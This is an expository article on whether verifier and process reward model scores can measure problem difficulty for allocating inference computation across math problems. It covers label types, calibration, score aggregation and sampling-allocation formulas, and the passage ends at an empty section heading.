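# Verifier scores as a measure of difficulty in adaptive inference computation

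## Verifiers, difficulty and the choice of how much to compute

A verifier is a model or program that scores a language model's solution to a problem, or a single step of that solution. The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers first used these scores to choose among several solutions to the same mathematics problem. Some methods now also use them to decide how much computation a problem should get. These methods treat a high score as a sign that the problem is easy and a low score as a sign that it is hard, and they usually give hard problems more computation. A score that is good enough for choosing between solutions may not be good enough for deciding how much to compute.

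### One problem, many attempts

In a class of thirty, twenty students score 80 on a test, eight score 90 and two score 100. The scores add up to 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 = 2,520, so the class average is 2,520 ÷ 30 = 84.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, shows an attempt at this question by a model built on GPT-4. The attempt sets up the right sum, then in its seventh step rewrites it as 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100, which turns one of the two scores of 100 into an 80. The remaining arithmetic is correct, but the answer, 83.33, is wrong. Yet the question is not hard for this model, which answered it correctly in 93.5% of its attempts.

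The solver is the model that writes the solution. It produces text a small piece at a time and draws each piece at random from a distribution over what could come next, so repeated attempts (samples) differ. The solver's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that are correct. A prefix is a question together with the steps written so far. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) define a prefix's success probability as the chance that a given solver, continuing from that point, ends with the correct answer. For the class-average problem, that chance is 93.5% before the solver writes anything. After the bad seventh step it is presumably much lower, even though the problem is the same, because the solver would have to go back and repair the sum.

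Random variation between attempts is a problem when the solver gets only one try, but it becomes useful when the solver can make many and keep the best. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used best-of-N with N = 100: they sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school problem, scored them all with a verifier and kept the one with the highest score. Beam search uses the verifier earlier. In the version that Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the solver might write 16 candidate first steps. The verifier scores them, the search keeps the best four, and the solver writes four possible next steps from each, for 16 in total. This repeats until the solutions are finished. Beam search could drop the bad seventh step above as soon as it appeared, whereas best-of-N would carry it through to the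 end. However, beam search depends on scores for unfinished solutions.

Both methods need a budget, and the simplest policy gives every problem the same one. Lightman and colleagues report pass rates that show the flaw in this policy. Their solver had a pass rate of 5.8% on a problem in modular arithmetic and 0.1% on a request to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose each problem gets 16 attempts. The class-average problem is already at 99.6% after two, so the other 14 add at most 0.4 percentage points. The modular arithmetic problem reaches 62%, and 64 attempts would have taken it to 98%. The trigonometry problem reaches only 1.6%, and needs almost 700 attempts for an even chance. An equal split therefore suits none of the three, though whether the trigonometry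 problem is worth 700 attempts is a separate question.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveys 221 papers that divide inference computation (the computation a trained model uses to produce answers) unevenly across inputs. Most of them vary something other than the number of attempts, such as the length of the reasoning or the choice of model, but at least 13 give the hardest inputs the most attempts. A rule that assigns attempts by difficulty must estimate difficulty before the right answer is known. Verifier scores are a convenient source of such estimates because best-of-N and beam search already compute them.

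### What the labels teach a score to mean

The meaning of a learned verifier's score depends on the labels in its training data. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on sampled solutions labeled right or wrong by the final answer alone, so the score estimates the probability that a solution ends in the right answer. Under this labeling, a solution that makes mistakes but reaches the right answer by luck counts as correct.

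A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately. Training one requires a label for every step, which developers have mostly obtained from human judgement, trial continuations, or continuations filtered by another model's judgement.

Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were ambiguous or did little to advance the solution. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no model solution to compare with, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these labels estimates the probability that a step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to score the whole solution. The labels carry very little information about whether the solver will go on to reach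 the right answer. For example, a good solution to the trigonometry problem starts by rewriting the tangent as sine over cosine. That step is correct and deserves a high score, but a solver with a pass rate of 0.1% will still almost certainly fail.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them in *Math-Shepherd* with automatically generated ones. A model called the completer finishes the solution several times from a given step, eight in their data, and each result is checked against the known answer. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that reach that answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. The paper defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A PRM that learns soft labels well therefore estimates the completer's probability of success from that step. Snell and colleagues generated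 continuations with their own solver, so their PRM's scores estimate that solver's chance of success and don't apply directly to a stronger or weaker one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes continuation labels as often noisy and highly sensitive to the model that writes the continuations.

Hard labels distort the meaning of the score further. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these labels fit a standard language-model training pipeline. A hard label is positive if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the label is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is 57% when p is 10% and 94% when p is 30%. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would give a score of 0.94 to a prefix from which the completer fails 70% of the time.

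Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that a step's correctness is a property of the step itself, while the chance of eventual success also depends on the model that completes the solution. They reserve the term PRM for a judge of the current step and call a predictor of future success a value model. Continuation labels conflate correctness with the chance of success. In the class-average attempt, a completer that happened to recompute the total from the original scores would reach 84, so the false seventh step would get a positive hard label.

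Their remedy, consensus filtering, uses a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a judge to check every step. A solution stays in the training set only if the judge and the continuation labels place the error at the same step. In their trial, about 40% of 860,000 samples remained. Filtering makes the score a closer measure of correctness. It also tends to remove cases in which a step's correctness doesn't match its prospects, as the table shows for two such steps, assuming the judge assesses both correctly.

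| Source of the label | Correct step, but the completer almost never finishes the problem | Wrong step, but the completer often repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Positive | Negative |
| Share of successful continuations (soft) | Near 0 | Well above 0 |
| Any successful continuation (hard) | Almost always 0 | Usually 1 |
| Consensus of continuations and judge | Usually dropped from training | Usually dropped from training |

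Filtered data contains few steps like these, so when a process reward model (PRM) is trained on it, the model's scores for these steps depend on how it generalizes from other cases.

Two process reward models (PRMs) can give the same step a score of 0.4 but be estimating different things, and this affects how step scores should be combined into one score for the solution. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but not if each is a forecast of the final outcome. Three successive forecasts of 0.9 mean that the solution has an estimated 90% chance of being correct, but their product is 0.73. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on continuations, and the product or the minimum for those trained on judgements of correctness. Labelling methods are still changing. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for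 example, trains PRMs from the probabilities that a language-model judge assigns.

### Three senses of difficulty

"Difficulty" is just as ambiguous. Its most familiar meaning is a level that people assign to a problem. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems, each tagged with a difficulty from 1 to 5. Other datasets infer the level from students' results in real exams. Either way, the level stays the same whichever model attempts the problem.

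A different measure of difficulty is one minus a solver's pass rate, which depends on both the problem and the solver. Lightman and colleagues sorted problems into fifths this way, as Snell and colleagues did later. As Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, "Difficulty is subjective: it depends on the actor facing the task." It also depends on what counts as success, since a problem that is hard to solve in one attempt may be easy to solve in ten.

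The human level and the pass rate roughly agree, but less so as models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 American competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained a simple predictor to estimate the solver's chance of success from its internal activations before it wrote anything. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rank correlation (a measure of agreement in order, from −1 to 1) between this predicted difficulty and the students' difficulty fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the highest. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that when models were asked to estimate how hard people find problems, their estimates agreed more with one another than with the difficulty that people actually experienced. The human level is therefore at best a rough substitute for the pass rate when deciding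 how much computation a solver needs.

Difficulty also varies within a solution. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a geometry problem in which one step applies a complex theorem and another just substitutes numbers. It measures local difficulty as one minus the average verifier score of the next steps the solver would write. *SAT* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a method for shortening the reasoning of models that think at length, instead uses one minus the score of the step the solver has just written.

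These two measures can give very different results. The class-average problem is easy by any human scale, and its pass rate is high. The seventh step of the printed attempt is wrong, however, and the paper's PRM detected the error. On the single-step measure, a low score there makes that point in the solution hard. The average over all the steps the solver might have written there would make it easy, because the solver usually gets the problem right and so most of those steps were presumably sound. The error seems to be a slip rather than a sign of difficulty.

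### The assumption and the decisions that rest on it

The assumption under examination is that the lower a verifier's score, the harder the problem or step is for the solver.

Huang and colleagues write that a lower PRM score "indicates a higher difficulty level", and so calls for more reasoning. They start from the pass rate as a measure of a problem's difficulty and apply the same idea to single steps. A step is hard, they argue, if it is unlikely to lead to a correct solution, and PRMs exist to estimate that likelihood. That account of PRMs fits those trained on soft continuation labels fairly well, but it fits those trained on human judgements of correctness much less well, for the reasons above.

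Park and colleagues are more cautious about the common reading of PRM scores as probabilities of eventual success. They too use that probability as a proxy for difficulty, but they point out that it depends on the solver and the search method, neither of which the PRM receives as input. They also distinguish ranking candidates, which is all that best-of-N and beam search require, from setting a budget, which requires accurate probabilities. A verifier that returned a tenth of every true probability would still pick the same solutions, but its scores would give the wrong budget. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct attempt, a solver needs five attempts if each has a 50% chance of success and 59 if each has a 5% chance.

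The choice of how many samples to draw, N, relies most directly on the assumption that verifier scores measure difficulty. A low score at the start of a problem leads to a larger N, and a high score to a smaller one. In beam search, the corresponding choice is how many partial solutions to keep and how many continuations to try from each. Park and colleagues adjust both.

Other methods decide step by step whether to try again. LATTS accepts a proposed step with a probability that rises with its verifier score, and otherwise has the solver write another. It therefore makes many tries when every candidate for a step scores low, up to 32 in the standard setting. If none is accepted, the method can take the best of the rejected candidates, go back a step, start the solution over, or stop and return "I don't know".

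The assumption is harder to apply to decisions about when to stop, because a low score can be a reason either to compute more or to stop. SAT prompts the solver to reason briefly when recent scores have all been high and at length when they have all been low. If the scores stay very low even with longer reasoning, SAT treats the step as too difficult and prompts the solver to wrap up.

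## What a score must mean to measure difficulty

Depending on its training labels, a PRM's score may estimate whether the step just written is correct or the probability that a solution continued from the prefix will succeed. Reading the score as difficulty treats it as an estimate of a third quantity, the chance that the solver gets the next step wrong.

These quantities can easily differ. In the invented cases below, a solution needs one trick that the solver finds one time in ten, and everything else is routine.

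| Where the solver is | Latest step correct? | Success probability | Chance that the next step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps sound, and the trick comes next | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All steps sound, with a routine step next and then the trick | Yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trick done, and only routine steps remain | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Latest step wrong, and the solver never goes back | No | 0 | Unclear |

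The last entry is unclear because it is hard to define a correct step once the solution contains an error. In the class-average attempt, for example, the later steps apply correct arithmetic to a wrong total. For this reason, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* records only the position of the first error. Lightman and colleagues' labellers also mostly stopped at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues deleted the later steps from their continuation data. PRMs trained in these ways are given few examples of steps that follow a mistake, so their scores for such steps are extrapolations.

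Step correctness is undefined before the solver has written anything, because there is no step to judge. Success probability is still defined at that point and equals the pass rate. A method that chooses N before drawing the first sample therefore needs an estimate of success probability, which a judge of step correctness can't supply.

### A written step and a step still to come

In SAT, Huang and colleagues define difficulty as one minus the score of the step just written, and use it to decide how the solver writes the next one. The solver reasons briefly if difficulty stays below 0.2 for several steps in a row and at length if it stays above 0.6. The method thus assumes that difficulty persists from one step to the next, which is reasonable if hard steps come in clusters. If a single hard step falls among routine ones, the score can reveal its difficulty only after the solver has written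 it.

LATTS looks forward instead. In symbols, the local difficulty that Uscidda and colleagues use is

Δ = 1 − E[score of the next step],

where E is the average over the steps that the solver might write, weighted by how often it would write them. LATTS never calculates this average. It accepts each candidate at random, with a probability equal to the candidate's score, so the chance that any one draw passes is the average score, 1 − Δ. The draws are independent, so the expected number of trials up to the first acceptance is 1/(1 − Δ). That is two trials at a local difficulty of 0.5, ten at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The usual cap of 32 trials matters at the top of this range: at 0.99 the solver writes about 27 candidates on average, and 72% of the time none of them passes.

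A variant of LATTS accepts every candidate that scores at or above a fixed threshold, which changes the local difficulty. Suppose half the candidates for a step score 0.7 and the other half 0.995. Local difficulty is 0.15 under the random rule, 0 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.5 with a threshold of 0.99, although the solver, the prefix and the verifier are the same in all three cases. Local difficulty therefore depends partly on how strict a rule the designer chose, and values from different rules are not comparable.

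The two definitions give opposite results in a simple case. Suppose a solver gets a certain step right one time in five, and a perfect verifier scores right steps 1 and wrong steps 0. The average score is 0.2, so local difficulty is 0.8 and LATTS needs five trials on average. The step it finally accepts scores 1, so SAT's definition assigns a difficulty of 0 to what may be the hardest step in the solution.

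The disagreement comes from selection. If the solver wrote one step and kept it, SAT's measure would be right on average, because it would be 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.8. A single score is still crude, since it is always 0 or 1. Averaging the scores of 16 candidates would cut the typical error from 0.4 to 0.1, but would require writing 15 extra steps. Once a verifier filters the candidates, however, the low-scoring ones never enter the solution, so the scores of the remaining steps are biased upward. Measuring step difficulty from a solution produced by beam search or LATTS therefore requires keeping the rejected candidates' scores too.

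The meaning of local difficulty also depends on the verifier. Uscidda and colleagues describe the score as reflecting how likely a step is to be "correct or helpful in progressing toward a valid final answer", which covers two of the three quantities. In reinforcement learning, the action value is the expected chance of success after a particular action, and the state value is the chance of success from the current situation. *AgentPRM* (2025), which trains PRMs for models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, uses both. In a written solution, the state is the prefix and the action is the next step. The state value is the average of the action values over the steps that the solver would write. For example, if half of a solver's next steps leave it with a 60% chance of success and half with a 20% chance, its chance before writing the step is 40%.

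If the verifier forecasts success, one minus the average score measures the difficulty of the entire rest of the solution, not just the current step. In the second row of the table, where a routine step comes before the trick, every candidate for the routine step would score 0.1. LATTS would write ten candidates on average, for no gain, for a step that the solver cannot get wrong. With four routine steps first, it would need 50 trials to get past the trick, compared with 14 if the verifier judged only whether each step was correct.

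Uscidda and colleagues mostly avoid this problem through their choice of verifiers. One is the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels, and the other is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to assess whether a step is correct. Both produce scores that are closer to judgments of correctness than to forecasts, so local difficulty in these experiments should be close to the chance that the next step is wrong. Replacing these verifiers with a PRM trained on soft continuation labels would change what local difficulty measures, and therefore the method itself.

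### Three causes of a low score

Even with a suitable verifier, a low score has several possible causes, and the right response differs between them.

If the solution is sound so far and the next step is hard, most candidates for that step will score low and a few will score high. The right response is then to write more candidates, because a good one will eventually turn up.

Once the solver has made an error, generating more candidates for the next step rarely helps. Suppose the solver corrects the false total in the class-average attempt 5% of the time, and the verifier predicts success accurately. Candidates for the next step then have an average score of 0.05, and LATTS writes 20 of them on average before one passes. Going back to rewrite the bad step takes less computation, since this solver would usually get it right.

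The third possibility is that the problem is too hard for the verifier. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. A 7-billion-parameter PRM that they had trained on soft continuation labels correctly accepted 93% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems, but only 40% of those to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. More attempts by the solver don't fix this, because the verifier would keep rejecting correct solutions. A different check is needed, such as a stronger verifier, a program that tests the answer, or a vote among the solver's own answers. Filtering the labels helped a good deal. The team's released PRM of the same size accepted 83% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions. However, Bae found that most of the learned reward models he tested on hard problems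 barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

Problems that a verifier has trouble scoring may also be hard for solvers, and that could be enough to sort problems roughly by difficulty. But the verifier's trouble is a poor reason to use more computation on a problem, since extra attempts help only if the verifier can identify the good ones.

The pattern of scores can help distinguish the causes of low scores. A hard step after a sound prefix produces mixed scores. An earlier error tends to produce uniformly low scores, which recover when the solver goes back past the mistake. If the solver had a one-in-five chance of writing an acceptable step, 14 rejections in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so a run that long is a reason to suspect the prefix or the verifier. With a forecasting verifier, a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 points to a bad step, while a score that has been 0.1 from the start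 points to a hard problem. A failing verifier is the hardest cause to detect because its scores can show any of these patterns, so finding it requires problems with known answers.

SAT has only one score per step, which doesn't show whether the alternatives were better. LATTS scores many candidates, but with its standard settings it backtracks only after all 32 have failed.

### The acceptance rate mixes two things

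The problem of verifier error has a simple mathematical form when the verifier's decision is to accept or reject. Let p be the chance that the solver writes a correct step. Let α be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong steps that pass, and β the false rejection rate, the share of correct steps that fail. The observed acceptance rate is then

a = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

The first term counts the correct steps that pass, and the second counts the wrong steps that pass. In LATTS with a threshold, a equals 1 − Δ, so local difficulty includes the verifier's errors as well as the solver's.

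If the solver gets a step right half the time (p = 0.5), and the verifier rejects 40% of correct steps (β = 0.4) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (α = 0.1), then a = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. If a much harder step has p = 0.1, and the verifier has β = 0.1 and α = 0.3, then a = 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36. The harder step looks slightly easier, and LATTS would spend 2.8 trials on it on average, compared with 2.9 on the other.

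Of the steps that pass, 0.30 ÷ 0.35 = 86% are correct in the first case and 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25% in the second. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses the same formula for whole answers and shows that, if a system picks at random among the accepted answers to a problem, this share limits how often the chosen answer can be correct. More samples make it likelier that at least one answer passes, but they do not raise that limit.

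The formula can be rearranged as a = α + p(1 − α − β), so the acceptance rate a rises from α to 1 − β as p goes from 0 to 1. Iyengar reports both of these rates for a pool of eight language models that judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for every problem, a problem that the solver never got right would still have an acceptance rate of about 51%, and one that it always got right would have a rate of about 93%. Difficulty measured as one minus the acceptance rate would then range only from 0.07 to 0.49, instead of from 0 to 1. These values would still rank the problems correctly, but they would be useless as probabilities.

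If someone knows α and β, they can solve for p:

p = (a − α) / (1 − α − β).

In the examples above, this gives (0.35 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 and (0.36 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.1, so the correction separates the two steps. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate both error rates from a set of examples with known labels.

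The correction divides by 1 − α − β, which is small when the verifier barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result then becomes unstable. With α and β both at 0.45, an error of 0.02 in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 0.2 in p. If α and β add up to 1, the acceptance rate is the same at every level of difficulty, so p cannot be recovered from it.

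The error rates also change with difficulty, which is a second weakness. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar found rank correlations with difficulty of 0.54 for the judges' rate of accepting correct answers and 0.65 for their rate of accepting wrong ones. Ignoring this led to an overestimate of the gain from extra judge calls. With 64 samples per question, going from one call per answer to nine raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while a forecast that used the same error rates for every question predicted 10.0. A single pair of rates is therefore suspect for comparing easy problems with hard ones, which is the aim here.

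Unit tests for code have the same problem with β close to zero. The tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) accept all correct programs and also some wrong ones. The solvers finish the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be a false positive. If the solver can't do a task at all, every acceptance is false, but each one still makes the task look easier.

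### Combining step scores builds in length

Some methods need one score for a whole solution, which can be calculated from the step scores in several ways. The table compares solutions of 10 and 30 steps in which every step scores 0.95, and the same solutions with the score of one step, other than the last, lowered to 0.05.

| Rule | 10 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps, one bad | 30 steps, one bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
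| Product | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 28.5 | 8.6 | 27.6 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores makes the 30-step solution look much harder than the 10-step one, even though no single step is worse. Adding them makes it look easier, and the 30-step solution scores far higher than the flawless 10-step one even when it contains a serious error. The mean and the minimum don't change with length if all the scores are equal. But the mean dilutes a single bad step, especially in a long solution, and the minimum is more likely to be low by accident when there are more steps. If a verifier mistakenly gives 5% of good steps a low score, a sound 10-step solution has a 40% chance of containing at least one such step, and a sound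 30-step solution has a 79% chance.

The product falls as a solution gets longer, and whether this is an error depends on what the scores mean. If 0.95 is the true chance that each step is correct, and mistakes are independent, then a 30-step solution has only a 21% chance of being free of error, and length is a legitimate part of difficulty. But the number of steps depends partly on formatting. Huang and colleagues start a new step at each line break, whereas Uscidda and colleagues require a blank line. If someone splits a step with a 95% chance of being correct into three smaller ones, each should score about 0.983, so that the product stays the same. A PRM that gives 0.95 to any reasonable-looking line, whatever its size, will make a solution look harder just because it has more line breaks.

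This matters less for choosing between solutions than for measuring difficulty. Lightman and colleagues noted that the product slightly penalises solutions with more steps, but when they used their PRM to pick the best of 1,860 solutions, accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured the effect on selection more directly. In pools of 32 solutions by the open model QwQ-32B-Preview, he replaced one candidate with a rescored copy of another that had a single step deleted. Across seven verifiers and two mathematics benchmarks, this changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was small for the Qwen PRM, the strongest known of the seven. With that PRM on unedited pools, the two rules selected different solutions for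 216 of 500 MATH-500 problems but got almost the same number right, 372 for the product and 369 for the geometric mean.

A rule for choosing among solutions can be sensitive to length and still pick the right answer, since many of the solutions reach the same answer. A budget rule lacks this protection because it uses the score itself, so it will treat problems scored 0.60 and 0.21 as very different.

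The minimum can also hide where the difficulty lies. Zhang and colleagues found that for four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In those cases the minimum mostly reflects the final answer and gives little indication of which part of the reasoning was hard.

### What each use requires

To sort problems from easiest to hardest, a score only has to rank them correctly. Best-of-N needs a different kind of ranking because it compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose a verifier scores two solutions to an easy problem 0.5 and 0.4, and two solutions to a hard one 0.9 and 0.7, with the better solution scoring higher each time. It would pick the better solution to each problem, but its scores would rank the hard problem as the easier one.

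Iyengar's data on software repair show that the two abilities can differ in practice. A language-model verifier scored a correct fix above a wrong one 79% of the time when the fixes could come from different issues, but 75% of the time when they came from the same issue. Part of its apparent skill came from scoring whole issues high or low, and an issue's average score correlated with how often the solver fixed it (0.59). That average helps sort issues by difficulty but doesn't help choose between two fixes to the same issue.

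A score has to be calibrated if it is used to set the number of samples. Park and colleagues calculate the number needed for a target chance C of at least one correct attempt as log(1 − C) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability that a single attempt is correct. If a verifier returned the square root of p, a problem with p = 0.05 would score 0.22. For a 95% target, the formula would then assign 12 samples instead of 59, and the actual chance of at least one correct attempt would be 46%.

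The formula is far more sensitive to errors for hard problems. Mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 cuts the number of samples from 299 to 149, while mistaking 0.50 for 0.51 leaves it at five. A verifier could therefore have a small average calibration error and still be badly wrong about how many samples the hardest problems need.

A useful score must be calibrated and must also distinguish easier problems from harder ones. Suppose half of a set of problems have a success probability of 0.45 and half 0.05, and the verifier gives them all 0.25. The score is perfectly calibrated, because a quarter of attempts succeed. The formula assigns 11 samples to every problem, which is more than enough for the easier half but gives each problem in the harder half only a 43% chance of at least one success. Park and colleagues point out that a predictor that always returns the average success rate gets a perfect result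 on some standard measures of calibration.

Finally, the score has to match the solver in use. A PRM that judges only correctness gives a weak solver and a strong one the same score for the same step, though LATTS accounts for the solver by averaging over the steps that solver would write. A PRM that forecasts success depends instead on the completer. *SCAN* (2025) treats the completer's mistakes as noise because they make correct steps look wrong. But a measure of difficulty should capture those mistakes if the completer and the solver are the same model. If the solver is much stronger, they make problems look harder than they are for it.

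Huang and colleagues trained SAT's small verifier on solutions by one 7-billion-parameter model, using another process reward model's scores as targets, and then used it to steer nine different models. The verifier's inputs include measures of the current solver's uncertainty about its own words, so it has some information about which model it is scoring. But the same uncertainty may not mean the same chance of success in all nine models.

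An acceptance threshold may need adjusting for a new solver. Iyengar compared wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. When he reset the threshold so that 90% of each solver's correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. Without that adjustment, switching to the stronger solver would raise the acceptance rate both because the problems are easier for it and because a larger share of its wrong answers pass.

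The score must also match the search method. If a solver gets the one hard step of a problem right 20% of the time, it has a 20% chance of solving the problem with a single continuation. That chance rises to 67% if it writes five candidates for the step and a perfect verifier picks among them. A score calibrated on single continuations would indicate a hard problem in both cases, so a system that already searches at every step would allocate computation for the same difficulty twice.

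## Does knowing the difficulty tell you how much to spend?

Even a system with a perfect measure of difficulty, such as its solver's exact pass rate on every problem, would need a rule for deciding how many attempts each problem gets. The usual rule, which gives harder problems more attempts, follows from one reasonable goal but conflicts with another.

### Attempts needed to reach a target

The goal that supports the rule is to give every problem the same chance of being solved. For the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts to reach a target C, the chance that they all fail must be no more than 1 − C. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that means

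(1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

Park and colleagues use this formula, rounding the result up. With a target of 99%, it gives 2 attempts for a pass rate of 90%, 13 for 30% and 459 for 1%. At low pass rates, N is roughly 4.6 ÷ p, so halving the pass rate doubles the number of attempts. The same formula applies to beam search. If the search keeps eight partial solutions, each gets about N/8 continuations, with p set to the lowest success probability among the eight.

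The formula ensures only that the generated solutions will probably include a correct one. Park and colleagues state that, for the final answer to be right 99% of the time, the verifier must also pick a correct solution whenever there is one.

The formula also sets no limit on the number of attempts. N grows without bound as p approaches zero, so any real system needs a cap. Park and colleagues stop at 64 attempts in their best-of-N experiments. With a 99% target, every problem with a pass rate below about 7% reaches that cap, so a problem that the solver gets right 6% of the time receives the same 64 attempts as one that it can never solve. A problem with a 1% pass rate has a 47% chance of success instead of 99%. Park and colleagues concede that giving the hardest problems the maximum may be optimistic, and note that a system could instead answer "I don't know" or pass the problem to a stronger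 model.

### What one more attempt is worth

The other goal is to solve as many problems as possible with a fixed total number of attempts. Researchers call the share of problems solved by at least one attempt coverage. After k attempts at a problem, one more adds to coverage only if the first k all fail and the next one succeeds. The probability of that is

p(1 − p)^k,

which is the marginal value of the next attempt.

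With the earlier pass rates of 30% and 1%, the first attempt at the easier problem adds 0.3 to the chance of solving it, the second 0.21, the tenth 0.012 and the eleventh 0.0085. The first attempt at the harder problem adds 0.01, so the easier problem should get ten attempts before the harder one gets any. The harder problem should then get the next 17, because the value of its attempts falls by only 1% each time. The easier problem should therefore get more of the attempts if the total is below 20, and the harder one should if it is above 20.

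Repeating this comparison gives the best allocation for any number of problems, as long as the next attempt always goes to the problem where it is worth most. This greedy procedure works because the value of another attempt at a problem can only fall as the problem receives more attempts.

Unlike the greedy procedure, the target formula stops allocating attempts to an easier problem when another attempt there would still help more than one on a harder problem. When it stops, the chance that every attempt has failed is 1 − C, so one more attempt would raise the chance of success by p(1 − C). With a 99% target, that gain is 0.003 for the problem with a 30% pass rate and 0.0001 for the one with a 1% pass rate, a 30-fold difference.

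After k attempts, the marginal value of another is highest for a problem with pass rate p = 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. The greedy procedure therefore gives the most attempts to problems of intermediate difficulty. If the budget runs out when no remaining attempt is worth more than 0.01, a problem with a pass rate of 90% gets 2 attempts, one at 30% gets 10, one at 5% gets 32 and one at 2.7% gets 37. The number then drops quickly, to 16 at a pass rate of 1.2% and none below 1%.

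Bae derives the general form of this curve. Let r = −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small, and let λ be the marginal value at which the budget runs out. If attempts could be divided into fractions, the best number would be

k = ln(r/λ) / r,

or zero if r is less than λ. The peak is at r = eλ, where e is about 2.72. A larger budget lowers λ and so moves the peak toward harder problems. Bae claims no credit for the result, which is closely related to work from the 1950s on how to distribute effort in a search.

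The table shows how much the choice of rule can matter when dividing 48 attempts among the three problems whose pass rates Lightman and colleagues reported. It compares the equal split, the greedy procedure and three "harder gets more" rules: tiers in a fixed ratio, attempts in proportion to 1 − p, and the target formula. With a 95% target, the formula gives 2, 51 and 2,995 attempts, so it needs a cap of 23 per problem to stay within the budget.

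| Rule | Class average (93.5%) | Modular arithmetic (5.8%) | Trigonometry (0.1%) | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.63 |
| Tiers of 21:30:45 | 10 | 15 | 23 | 1.61 |
| In proportion to 1 − p | 2 | 22 | 24 | 1.75 |
| Target formula with a cap | 2 | 23 | 23 | 1.77 |
| Highest marginal value first | 3 | 45 | 0 | 1.93 |

The best allocation solves 0.30 more problems than the equal split. The capped formula gains 0.13, or 45% of the possible gain. It rightly takes attempts away from the easy problem but gives half of them to the trigonometry problem, where they barely help. That problem should get its first attempt only after the other two have had 71 in total.

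These calculations assume that the system fixes the number of attempts in advance. The best allocation changes if it can check each answer with certainty and stop at the first correct one. Each attempt at an unsolved problem then has probability p of solving it, however many have already failed, so the best policy is to work from the easiest problem to the hardest, moving on when each is solved. With 48 attempts, the class-average problem would use about one on average and the modular arithmetic problem about 16, which leaves about 31 for the trigonometry problem. The hardest problem still gets the most attempts, without taking any from the others. A system that keeps sampling until it succeeds may therefore spend most of its computation on hard problems and still be allocating it well, as long as it doesn't reserve those attempts for the hardest problem before working through the others.

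### A replay with true pass rates

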